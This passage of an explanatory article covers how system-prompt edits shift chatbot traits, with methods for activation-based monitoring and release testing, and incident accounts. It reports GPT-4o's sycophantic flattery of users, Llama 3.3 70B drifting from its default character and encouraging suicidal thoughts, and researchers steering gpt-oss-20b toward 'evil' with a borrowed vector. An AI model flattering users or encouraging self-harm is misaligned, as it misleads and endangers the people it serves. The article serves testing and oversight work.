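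That mistake is realistic. In a game about making amends, steering tripled the altruism ratings but increased the amount offered by only half. In a game about trusting someone who had betrayed the model, a forgiveness vector made Qwen talk more about rebuilding confidence but send less money, and the judge rated these replies as more forgiving. For a chatbot that can issue refunds or book appointments, a tester should check its actions as well as any reading or rating of its words.

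*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tracked the character of Gemma-2-27B-it in 2,940 simulated conversations. The simulated users had contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. To do this, the researchers projected the model's activations onto a few broad axes that summarise many trait vectors. One axis runs from agreeable to antagonistic.

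Gemma mirrored its users' personalities without being told to. The average readings for contrasting users differed by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations. Even at 3.4, two bell curves of equal width would overlap by only about 9%. The difference was statistically significant in 54% to 94% of conversation topics after a correction for false discoveries. An independent judge and simple measurements of the text supported the readings, which is evidence that the changes were visible in Gemma's writing.

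A developer who adds a line about mirroring a user's tone, as xAI did, may therefore be strengthening something the chatbot already does.

The topic of conversation also affected the readings. When the simulated users had no particular personality, the topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variation in Gemma's position on the trait axes, with creative writing and politics at opposite ends of the agreeable–antagonistic axis. If the café developer compared last month's conversations with this month's, a few more questions about politics could look like a change in the model's character.

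### Distance from the default character

A tester who doesn't know which traits to measure can start by checking whether the chatbot has moved away from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, introduced a reading for this. The researchers had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost, and averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role. They also averaged its activations when it was behaving normally. The axis is the difference between normal behaviour and the average role:

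$$v_{\text{Assistant}} = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

A lower projection onto this vector means the model is further from its default character. In Qwen 3 32B, traits at the Assistant end include transparent, grounded and flexible, while those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic.

The axis seems to capture something important about these models. It closely resembles the direction along which the roles differ most, and the roles fall in a similar order along that direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B's activations moved steadily away from the Assistant end of the axis, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range on the axis made its replies less harmful.

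But very different changes can produce the same reading. A chatbot that becomes poetic and one that becomes spiteful might move equally far from the Assistant end, though only the spiteful one would worry the café developer. A single axis leaves out much of the variation among roles. The researchers needed between 4 and 19 axes, depending on the model, to account for 70% of it.

In Qwen 3 32B, the third most important axis seems to run from empathetic roles, such as caregiver and counsellor, to blunt ones, such as hacker and spy. The default Assistant is somewhere in the middle. A bluntness line could therefore move the café chatbot far along this third axis while hardly changing its reading on the Assistant Axis. A low reading on the Assistant Axis is a good reason to run more tests, but the character may have changed even if the reading is normal.

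### How much changed, but not which trait

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much system prompts change a model's activations without choosing any trait in advance. Their method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of activations. Suppose a model reads the same question after two different system prompts. At one layer, the table $X$ has a row of activations for each token under one prompt, and $Y$ has the corresponding rows under the other. After subtracting each column's average to get $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$, the researchers calculate

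$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \bar Y^{\top}\bar X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \bar X^{\top}\bar X\rVert_F\,\lVert \bar Y^{\top}\bar Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Roughly speaking, CKA measures whether tokens that resembled each other under one prompt still resemble each other under the other. It equals 1 when the pattern is identical, even if all the activations have rotated together or grown by the same factor, and 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common.

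Usama and Chang gave 17 models 20 system prompts and 100 questions. They counted a layer as altered if the average CKA between its activations with and without a system prompt was below 0.95. The table gives the averages for the 14 smaller models.

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
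| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Prompt length did not explain the differences, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. Persona prompts further from a chatbot's normal style tended to alter more layers, from 36.2% of layers for a kindergarten teacher to 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor.

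The 0.95 threshold is well below what chance would produce. When the researchers compared activations under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997, with a spread of 0.003. They describe the threshold as about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their figures give about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003 ≈ 16. The error doesn't affect the results, because a drop of 16 standard deviations is still far too large to be chance.

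Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without deeply acting on them, which they think explains why users can so often talk a model out of such instructions. The low CKA figure is weak support for this because CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes any movement that a line adds equally to every token's activations. Suppose the sarcastic line from the earlier example moved every token by (3, 4). The sarcasm reading would rise by 5, and CKA would still be exactly 1. A safety line could likewise cause a large, uniform shift along the direction that controls refusal and barely change CKA.

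The researchers' own check suggests that the safety prompts did detectably change the activations. They trained a simple classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the change in activations. Its accuracy averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing, and exceeded 85% at every layer of the smaller models, including the layers where CKA was close to 1.

CKA doesn't distinguish between opposite changes either. The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely" produced almost the same pattern of CKA values across layers as the prompts that restricted the model, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang take this to mean that both kinds of instruction use the same internal pathways. That may be true, but the result doesn't show that the instructions affect behaviour in similar ways. A developer comparing system-prompt lines would need to know whether each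 one makes harmful compliance more or less likely, which CKA doesn't measure.

To connect CKA with behaviour, the researchers used ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of each model's replies overlapped under different prompts. Models with more altered layers also varied their wording more, with a correlation of 0.761 across the 17 models. But text overlap is a poor measure of traits. "The café will lose money" and "The café will not lose money" overlap by about 0.91 out of 1, although they contradict each other. Two equally polite replies could share hardly any words. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the prompt lines that alter the most layers within one model change its behaviour the most.

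The researchers also replaced activations at the most and least altered layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of 17 models, replacing those at the most altered layers changed the replies more. This is better evidence that the altered layers affect behaviour, though the test measured how much of a reply was computer code. A tester can use CKA to find layers that an edit has reorganised, but needs persona vectors or scored replies to find out how hostility changed.

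### When the prompt changes the trait's direction

A persona vector is useful for comparing two prompts only if the trait has the same direction under both. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML, 2026) suggests that it often does not. The researchers extracted vectors for the same traits while a model played different characters and found that the vectors, including the one for assertiveness, differed substantially between characters. These differences were accompanied by differences in how well the vectors detected and steered the trait.

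This is a serious problem for a test of off-target shifts, because a line that changes the chatbot's character, which the developer wants to detect, may also make the vector less accurate. Suppose the hostility direction is (1, 0) under the baseline prompt and (0.8, 0.6) under the edited one. Hostility of size 5 would move the activations by (4, 3), and the original vector would give a reading of 4 instead of 5. If the cosine similarity between the two directions were only 0.3, the reading would be 1.5.

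Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at many points during a model's initial training. The earliest vectors had an overlap of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. So a vector's success at steering isn't enough to show that it will give accurate readings under a new prompt.

To check whether the edit changes the trait vector itself, the tester can extract the vector twice, once with the baseline prompt and once with the edited prompt, and calculate how much the two overlap. If they are nearly the same, the tester can use either one. If they differ a lot, and the shift looks large with one and small with the other, the tester can't tell from these readings how much the trait has changed.

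The vector also depends on how the tester elicits the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several methods and found that each produced a working vector but emphasised a different side of the persona. Two testers' "hostility" vectors could therefore measure somewhat different things, so a report should include the instructions and questions the tester used to build the vector.

### Traits with no usable vector

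Some traits can't be measured this way because the model won't produce the examples. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, it refused to write evil replies, so one side of the subtraction had nothing to average. They classed four more of the 19 general traits as intractable in that model, compared with none in Qwen3-8B.

This limits the method most for seriously harmful traits, because well-trained models are most likely to refuse to demonstrate them. Those are also the traits for which developers would value the method most. The researchers partly solved the problem by extracting an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and adding it to the original model. The original model's average score for evil rose as high as 61.6 out of 100, though scores varied widely between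 replies. When the model still refused, it began to reason towards something harmful before refusing.

A borrowed vector might also work for readings, but Zeng and colleagues tested it only for steering. The developer would have to show that it gives higher readings for the original model's harmful replies than for its harmless ones. If that model rarely gives harmful replies, there will be few examples to test this with.

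### Movement that has little to do with the trait

A shift along a persona vector may also be part of a more general change. Hunter and colleagues looked in a model's activations for the clusters of traits they had found in behaviour. They took 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, and measured how far each copy's average activation on 50 neutral questions had moved from the original model's.

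In all 276 pairs, the two copies had moved in partly similar directions, with overlaps from 0.09 to 0.84. About half of each movement's length came from a direction common to all the copies, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. Once the researchers removed this common part, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the activations than pairs chosen at random. Of six clusters in the behavioural data, only the empathy cluster reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

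This is evidence against assuming that traits have the same structure in activations as in behaviour, but it has limited bearing on prompt edits. The copies were fine-tuned, not prompted. The directions were simple averages of movement, not contrasts between replies with and without a trait, so they aren't persona vectors. The experiment also used an earlier version of the trait battery, whose clusters differed from those in the main study.

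A prompt test still needs to account for any shift in activations that the sham lines have in common. If every sham line moves the chatbot's activations the same way, the tester can subtract their average shift before projecting the remainder onto the hostility vector.

The tester can also check the reading against control vectors, made by shuffling the labels on the extraction replies, so that the two groups no longer differ in the trait, and then following the same procedure. If the bluntness line moves the activations as far along many shuffled vectors as along the hostility vector, the hostility reading is not specific to hostility. Random directions are an easier test to pass. In a layer with 4,096 activation values, a movement of length 5 typically has a projection of only about 0.08 onto a random direction, so even a poor persona vector might look good by comparison. Moskvoretskii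 and colleagues used both kinds of control in their steering experiments. Zeng and colleagues used neither, and acknowledge that their results therefore can't separate the effect of a particular trait from the general effect of disturbing the activations.

### Readings that rise because the prompt names a trait

A system prompt that says "Never be hostile" contains the word "hostile". The model has to represent that word to follow the instruction, and this could raise a hostility reading even as the replies become kinder.

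The risk is probably greatest for readings taken before the model replies. Frising and Balcells's directions separated trait adjectives at the last token of a prompt, after the model had read the adjective but before it had written anything. This is useful evidence that the directions are related to the trait, but it also shows that a reading can respond to what a prompt mentions.

Karny and colleagues' user study doesn't resolve this. People designing a chatbot misjudged its scores on 11 of 15 traits, which the researchers take as a sign that designers need such a tool. But the scores came from activations, so the study shows only that people's expectations differed from the readings, not which of the two better matched how the chatbot then behaved.

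The developer can test for this problem with a few extra prompt lines. "Be hostile", "Never be hostile" and "Customers sometimes describe other cafés as hostile" all mention hostility, but only the first is an instruction to be hostile. If all three raise the reading by similar amounts, the reading mostly reflects the subject of the prompt.

Averaging over the reply instead of the prompt should help, but the model can still draw on the system prompt while it processes each word of its reply. To separate the influence of the system prompt from that of the reply's text, the developer can save the replies from both prompts and have the model process each set again under the other prompt. The average hostility readings below are invented to illustrate this.

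| | Processed under the baseline prompt | Processed under the edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies written under the baseline prompt | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Replies written under the edited prompt | 1.4 | 3.0 |

In the ordinary comparison, the reading rises by 2.0, from 1.0 to 3.0. But changing the prompt while keeping the replies identical raises it by 1.5, and changing the replies while keeping the prompt the same adds only 0.4 or 0.5. Most of the rise therefore comes from the line being in the prompt, not from what the chatbot wrote.

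The 1.5 shift could still be meaningful, because the model might have become more prone to hostility that these neutral questions don't provoke. The developer can check by running questions in which a user insults the chatbot and scoring the replies.

### When a reading is enough

Readings are most useful when a developer has more versions of a prompt than they can test. Suppose there are 200 possible wordings of the bluntness line. Scoring each on 24 traits with 100 questions per trait would take 480,000 replies. The developer could instead use readings to pick the 20 wordings that raise directness with the least movement towards hostility, and score only those, which would take 48,000 replies. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the battery will catch a bad wording that was kept, and the developer can do without the good wordings that were dropped. Readings can also help a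 developer find the few conversations worth reading among thousands.

Using a reading to skip a behavioural test is much riskier. The developer would first have to know how often a harmful shift leaves the reading unchanged. They could collect past edits that raised judged hostility by more than the equivalence margin and count how many the readings would have flagged. Even if the readings flagged all 30 edits in a sample of 30, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, and it could be higher for a new kind of line or a different model. No published experiment has measured this miss rate for ordinary lines in product prompts.

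Developers therefore have to use the chatbot's behaviour to judge whether a line is safe to release. This matters most for rare and serious harms, which an average activation reading can hide just as an average score can. It also matters when a line gives the chatbot a new character, because the trait vectors may no longer measure its traits accurately.

If a reading rises but the scored replies stay the same, the developer should try longer conversations and more provocative users before dismissing the reading. If the replies have become more hostile but the reading hasn't changed, the developer should rely on the replies, because they are what the café owner will see.

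## Checking a prompt change before release

A line can pass weeks of testing and still make a product worse. This happened in April 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The Claude Code length limit

While preparing Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.7, a new and rather wordy model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to shorten the model's output. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so the company shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. As part of an investigation already under way into complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6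 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The line harmed coding quality, so this case is evidence about release testing rather than trait shifts. Anthropic says the line caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes, but it published no scores for the separate combinations. It also did not say which evaluation's score dropped, how many tasks that evaluation contained, or how many other evaluations it ran. If the evaluation had 500 pass-or-fail tasks and the two prompts gave different results on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, and a 3-point drop in one model could be chance. The result is more convincing because a second model's score also dropped.

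Users could not have worked out the cause themselves. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and from 26 March a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic then introduced the length limit on the same day as a new model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic's fix. The user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround targeted five supposed faults at once, so it is weak evidence about the length limit.

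Anthropic promised to:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt;
- keep running ablations on the prompt's lines;
- use new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit;
- apply a change meant for one model only to that model;
- have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code;
- add a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable.

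Anthropic did not say whether the evaluations will cover traits such as honesty or sycophancy.

### ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. It said one joke business plan was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

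Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched its GPT-4o update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the old prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe", with the new one, which told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison initially suspected the "vibe" line, but later added that OpenAI had ruled it out and that other people had seen it in the prompt long before the update.

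OpenAI attributes the problem to training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company relied too much on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account attributes the problem to a line in the system prompt, and the second mentions the prompt only as a quick way to limit the damage. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that the company had changed both the model and the prompt, so the prompt may still have contributed.

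OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user ratings and released it. Lambert estimates that the company was checking hundreds of signals, so a different kind of test would have helped more than additional tests of the same kind. User ratings were a particularly poor check for sycophancy because people often like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings are good.

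### A procedure, applied to one line

No AI company appears to have published a full procedure for checking how a prompt edit changes a chatbot's traits. The following one is a proposal:

1. Write down what the line should change, by how much, and which other traits it might shift.
2. Set an equivalence margin for each of those traits.
3. Screen the line on a small number of questions.
4. Run the full trait battery under both prompts, with sham lines and paraphrases as controls.
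5. Run an open-ended comparison of the replies.
6. If a trait has moved too far, use ablations to find out why.
7. Release the change to a small share of users, monitor the same traits, and follow a written rule for when to go back.

This example uses the chatbot that advises small businesses, including the café owner. Its prompt already tells it to speak like an experienced shopkeeper, and the change adds the line "Be blunt and do not soften criticism." Both lines and all the results are invented.

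#### Before the full test

The developer wants directness to rise by at least 15 points. They worry about hostility, impatience, overconfidence, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, and set a margin for each. Lambert quotes a remark by Anthropic's Amanda Askell that supports setting these criteria first: "You write down tests and find a system prompt that passes them."

The developer uses 500 questions for hostility, 700 for harmful compliance and 200 for each of the other three feared traits. If the line affects none of these five traits, all five will pass together about 83% of the time. This assumes that per-question differences have a standard deviation of 8 for harmful compliance, which starts near zero, and 20 for the other four. Directness and 19 other traits get 100 questions each, for a total of 3,800.

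For the screen, the developer asks 20 questions about directness and each trait they worry might change, under both prompts, for a total of 240 replies. This reliably detects only shifts of about 12 points or more, but that is enough to reject an instruction that fails completely or does obvious harm.

The developer also runs 200 saved requests through both prompts and counts how often the chatbot switches between answering, refusing and referring the user to a human adviser. *RADE* (2026) proposes this statistic for any update:

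$$D = \Pr_x\left[g_0(x) \neq g_1(x)\right]$$

Here $g_0(x)$ and $g_1(x)$ are the types of outcome for request $x$ before and after the change. The new line changes six of the 200 outcomes, and rerunning the old prompt changes five, so the developer continues. As *RADE* acknowledges, $D$ can't detect a change in the content of an answer. If the developer has access to the model's activations, they could add persona-vector readings to the screen.

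The saved requests should include harmful ones and harmless ones that sound risky. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) found that giving a model an innocent role or personality in its system prompt can make it more or less likely to refuse requests.

#### The battery and the open-ended comparison

The battery requires 7,600 replies. Testing five sham (irrelevant) lines and two paraphrases on 100 questions for each feared trait requires another 3,500. Hostility rises by 6 points with the real line and by 5 and 7 points with the paraphrases, while the sham lines change it by between −1 and +2, so the line's meaning is probably the cause. The release decision should still count the full 6 points, including any part that an irrelevant line would also have caused, because users will be exposed to the whole increase.

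The developer should also rerun the product's ordinary tests, such as whether the chatbot calculates a café's costs correctly. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small models. With the rules, Qwen 2.5's score rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 on extracting data from text, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering from supplied documents with citations. That fall is too large to ignore, even though each case was run only once and the document test checked for citation marks and expected words, not whether the answer was true.

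For the open-ended comparison, the developer can run Pope and colleagues' search on the battery's existing replies, treating each trait's questions as one context. With 25 contexts, this costs about $2.25. The search suggests that the chatbot now asks fewer questions, and a test on 100 new questions confirms that "asks for missing information" has fallen by 12 points.

Two people also read 50 pairs of replies without knowing which prompt produced which. If either of them thinks something is off, the developer writes a test for it. OpenAI's testers had only a vague feeling that something was off, and the company overruled them because the scores were good.

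#### Finding the cause and deciding

The developer suspects the shopkeeper line, so they run the 500 hostility questions on the two combinations without it, which takes 1,000 replies. The bluntness line raises hostility from 3 to 5 without the shopkeeper line and from 3 to 9 with it, an interaction of 4 points. Deleting the shopkeeper line would not be enough, because the 90% interval for the remaining 2-point rise extends to 3.5, above the margin of 3.

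The developer tries three rewordings on questions saved for editing (400 replies) and picks "State the most serious problem in the first sentence." They add 200 questions on the new trait to the battery and rerun the whole comparison, which takes 8,000 replies. The table gives the shifts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Trait | Requirement | "Be blunt…" | "State the most serious problem…" |
|---|---|---|---|
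| Directness | Rise of at least 15 | +30 (26.7 to 33.3) | +22 (18.7 to 25.3) |
| Hostility | Rise below 3 | +6 (4.5 to 7.5) | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) |
| Harmful compliance | Rise below 1 | 0 (−0.5 to 0.5) | +0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Sycophancy | Rise below 5 | −13 (−15.3 to −10.7) | −8 (−10.3 to −5.7) |
| Impatience | Rise below 5 | +5.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | +1 (−1.3 to 3.3) |
| Overconfidence | Rise below 5 | +4 (1.7 to 6.3) | +2 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
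| Asks for missing information | Fall below 5 | −12 (−15.3 to −8.7) | −1 (−3.3 to 1.3) |

The developer rejects the original line. The replacement gives up some directness but meets every requirement, and none of the other 19 traits shifts significantly after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The developer can now release the replacement to a first group of users. The process used 21,540 replies in total.

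#### Gradual release

Software companies often give a new version to a few users first, which is called a canary release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied this method formally for cases where the model and its users' requests change at the same time. Commey proposes sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version and watching it for 24 to 48 hours before expanding the release.

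If the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, giving the new prompt to 10% of users produces about 2,000 replies in two days. The developer scores these and an equal number from users who still have the old prompt. Both sets have to come from the same two days, so that a change in what people ask isn't mistaken for an effect of the instruction. If hostility scores have a standard deviation of 25 under each prompt, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a 2.2-point rise. The actual chance is a little lower because replies in the same conversation resemble each other.

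Two thousand replies are too few to detect rare harms. If none of them encourages violence, the true rate could still be about 0.15%, or 15 replies a day after full release at 10,000 replies a day. A canary release limits how many people a bad instruction can affect, but in a small product it won't provide much evidence about rare harms.

The developer should write the rollback rule beforehand. For example, the rule could restore the old prompt if hostility is more than 3 points higher in the canary group, refusals double, or a person confirms that any reply encouraged violence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic triggers of this kind and warns that the logs need privacy protection. Hourly score checks will cause some false alarms, but restoring a prompt that recently worked does little harm.

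OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why checks have to happen before full release. OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday, but was not sure something was wrong until Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A developer who has changed only a prompt can usually revert it much faster.

### What companies already do

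The following table separates what Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have described from what remains a proposal for prompt edits.

| Step | Company practice or promise | Proposal only |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and margins | No published margins | Setting a limit for each trait in advance |
| Screen | OpenAI's experts try out each new model | Counting changed outcomes |
| Battery | Anthropic promises broad evaluations for every Claude Code prompt change, and OpenAI promises sycophancy tests for new models | A wide trait battery with sham lines |
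| Open-ended comparison | None published | Automated search with a blind test |
| Ablation | Anthropic and xAI say they ran ablations after complaints, and Anthropic promises to continue | Testing combinations of lines |
| Release | OpenAI first tests new models on a small number of users, and Anthropic promises gradual rollouts for some changes | Rollback rules based on traits |

Most entries in the middle column come from statements the companies made after something had gone wrong. Outsiders can't check whether the companies have kept the promises in those statements.

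### Developers with API access only

Many developers use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive replies. They can't read the model's activations this way, but every other step needs only its replies.

A bigger difficulty is that these developers control only part of what the model reads. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the provider's rules take priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's, but each may be unable to see some of the others' instructions. The new line may therefore interact with an instruction that the developer can't see and that the provider may later change.

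The developer should use a dated model version if the provider offers one, and rerun the baseline prompt regularly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a routine for these repeat tests. The developer writes a "production contract" defining unacceptable changes, groups the test cases by type of risk, runs each case several times, and compares the results with the contract's limits. If a provider's update pushes the results outside those limits, the developer adapts the prompt or switches to a fallback, then tests again.

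A developer who pays for every test reply has good reason to consider testing on a free open-weight model instead. That model changes only when the developer changes it, and the developer can read its activations. Hunter and colleagues also found that the side effects of system prompts agreed well across the two chat models they tested, but both were open-weight, so the agreement may not extend to the developer's paid model.

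Other experiments found larger differences between models:

- *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave three models personality prompts and compared the side effects with how traits go together in about 26,000 people. When prompts asked for a high level of a trait instead of a low one, the mismatch with people doubled in GPT-4o mini, from 0.34 to 0.69, but rose only from 0.30 to 0.37 in DeepSeek-V3.2.
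- Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b resisted personality changes that Qwen3-8B made readily, although they steered the models' activations instead of editing prompts.
- In Commey's experiment, the rules that lowered Qwen 2.5's score on answering from documents from 26 to 9 raised Llama 3's from 19 to 22. Someone who used Llama as a substitute for Qwen would have approved them.

A substitute model is useful for discarding bad wordings and deciding which traits to test first. The developer still needs to run the test battery on the model that users will get. They can find out how far to trust the substitute by testing ten or so past prompt edits on both models and comparing the trait shifts.

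### The cost of testing every edit

Fees are the smallest obstacle to running thousands of replies for each prompt edit, even for a developer who changes a prompt every day. A judge model costs $10 to $50 per 1,000 replies, according to Commey's summary of published figures, so judging all 21,540 replies in the example would cost roughly $200 to $1,100. Human judges would charge more than $21,000 for the same work. Generating the replies costs extra, but the developer writes the questions only once.

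Time is a bigger problem. A judge model takes hours, and somebody has to investigate each surprising result. Even with a Bonferroni correction, a developer who tests five harmless edits a week could get up to 13 false alarms a year. If each one leads to a round of ablations, people will start looking for ways around the tests.

Matching the tests to the risk is a reasonable compromise. In this proposal, the reply counts come from the example.

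| Tier | Typical edits | Tests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Updating a fact, such as opening hours | The screen, including refusals | 840 |
| Standard | Changing how the chatbot works, such as a length limit or a rule about tools | The screen, the battery, the product's ordinary tests and a gradual release | About 8,400 |
| Full | Changing tone, character or refusals, adding several lines at once, or changing the behaviour of a chatbot for patients or children | All seven steps, plus long conversations and hostile users | 12,000 or more |

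Grok's eleven added lines would have needed full testing both because they changed its tone and because they were added together. The Claude Code length limit is harder to classify, because it looks like a formatting change and a hurried developer might have put it in the light tier. To find out how often such mistakes happen, the developer can run the full battery on a random tenth of the light edits.

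Small edits can also add up. Ten edits could each raise hostility by 1 point, stay within a margin of 3, and together leave the chatbot 10 points more hostile. Every month or so, the developer should compare the current prompt with a fixed older version and apply the same margins to the total change.

Two other methods can save work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the prompt, the model or the main documents change. *CASPER* (2026) automatically chooses which groups of related tests to run first after a change. Such a ranking can help the developer find problems sooner, but side effects are too hard to predict to justify skipping the lowest-ranked tests.

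Emergencies are the most difficult exception. Neumann and colleagues note that providers often edit prompts in quick reaction to a problem, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night. Its fix told ChatGPT to be direct, which could have had its own side effects. If the old prompt was safe, the developer should restore it, which needs no new test. If new text is needed, the developer can run the screen before release and the full battery the next day.
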